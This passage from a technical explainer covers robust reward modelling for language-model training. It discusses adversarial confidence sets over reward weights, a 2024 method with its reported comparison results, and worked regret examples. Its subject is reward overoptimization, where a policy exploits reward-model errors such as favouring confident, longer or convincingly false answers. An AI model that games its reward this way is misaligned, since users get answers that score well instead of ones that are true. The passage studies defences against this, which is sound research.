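A budget on total error can also fit badly within a single prompt. Suppose a bias towards confident answers overrates 400 of 1,000 possible answers by 0.3 each. The total error is 120, so the budget must be at least 120 for the set to contain the true reward. But that budget also allows the adversary to raise the reward of a single answer by 120. A limit of 0.3 on each answer describes the bias much better, and for the regret rule it is equivalent to a total budget of 0.6.

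Linking the rewards of different prompts requires a different set of reward functions. A typical reward model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called features, and takes a weighted sum of them. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton et al., 2024) keeps the features fixed and lets the adversary choose the weights, which are the same for all prompts. The weights must lie in a confidence region around the fitted weights, and this region is narrower for combinations of features that occurred often in the comparisons.

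Suppose the only uncertain weight is the one on length, and it may be wrong by 0.1 per unit. The policy's answers are one unit longer than the reference answers on half of the prompts and one unit shorter on the other half. A method that penalises each answer separately subtracts 0.1 from every answer's reward. The shared adversary subtracts nothing on average, because the same error in the weight lowers the reward on one half and raises it equally on the other. If all the answers are one unit longer, both methods subtract 0.1.

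Zhang and colleagues tested their method on dialogue and summarisation, with GPT-4 and human labellers comparing the answers. Against a version that used the same uncertainty estimates but penalised each answer separately, their method won 36% of dialogue comparisons, lost 24.5% and tied the rest. On summaries it won 67% and lost 30%. Part of the gain may come from the reference answers, which only the full method used in its objective. Reference answers clearly mattered for summaries, where the full method beat a version of itself without them by 74% to 17%.

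The shared set still depends on the reward model's features. If they don't distinguish a true answer from a convincing false one, no choice of weights can represent the mistake. A developer can look for shared errors by grouping prompts by subject and checking whether careful judges disagree with the learned reward in the same direction in every group. In Liu, Sun and Zheng's version, the reward is a weighted sum of features that people can name, so the worst-case weights show which features the policy relies on too heavily.

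### Checking the trained policy

The solution for each prompt assumes that the policy can change its response to each prompt independently. In a real language model, the same parameters affect the answers to all prompts, so an update that improves one answer may make another worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their exact solution as a guide to the direction of training.

Suppose two prompts each have a blunt answer and a gentle one. The learned rewards for the blunt and gentle answers are 1.0 and 0.8 at the first prompt and 0.8 and 1.0 at the second, with a budget of 0.5 at each prompt. A policy that can tell the prompts apart gives the higher-scoring answer 70% of the time at each, for a worst-case regret of 0.21. A policy that must use the same mix for both can do no better than 50/50, for a worst-case regret of 0.35. Comparing it only with policies that have the same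 limitation would give a regret of 0.25 and miss part of the shortfall. To detect this problem, a developer can train a separate copy on a small group of prompts and check whether it does much better on them than the general model.

Applying the regret formula to the trained policy's own answers also gives only a lower bound on the worst-case regret, because the sample may not include the rival answer that would produce the most regret. When answers are long, each complete answer has a probability close to zero, so the adversary can add almost the whole budget to one of them without helping the policy. The worst-case regret is then at least about δ, however good the policy is. The formula also treats two paraphrases as unrelated answers, although a judge who likes one will usually like the other. Grouping answers that say the same thing before applying the formula would give a more meaningful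 figure, provided the people who check the groups agree that the differences in wording don't matter.
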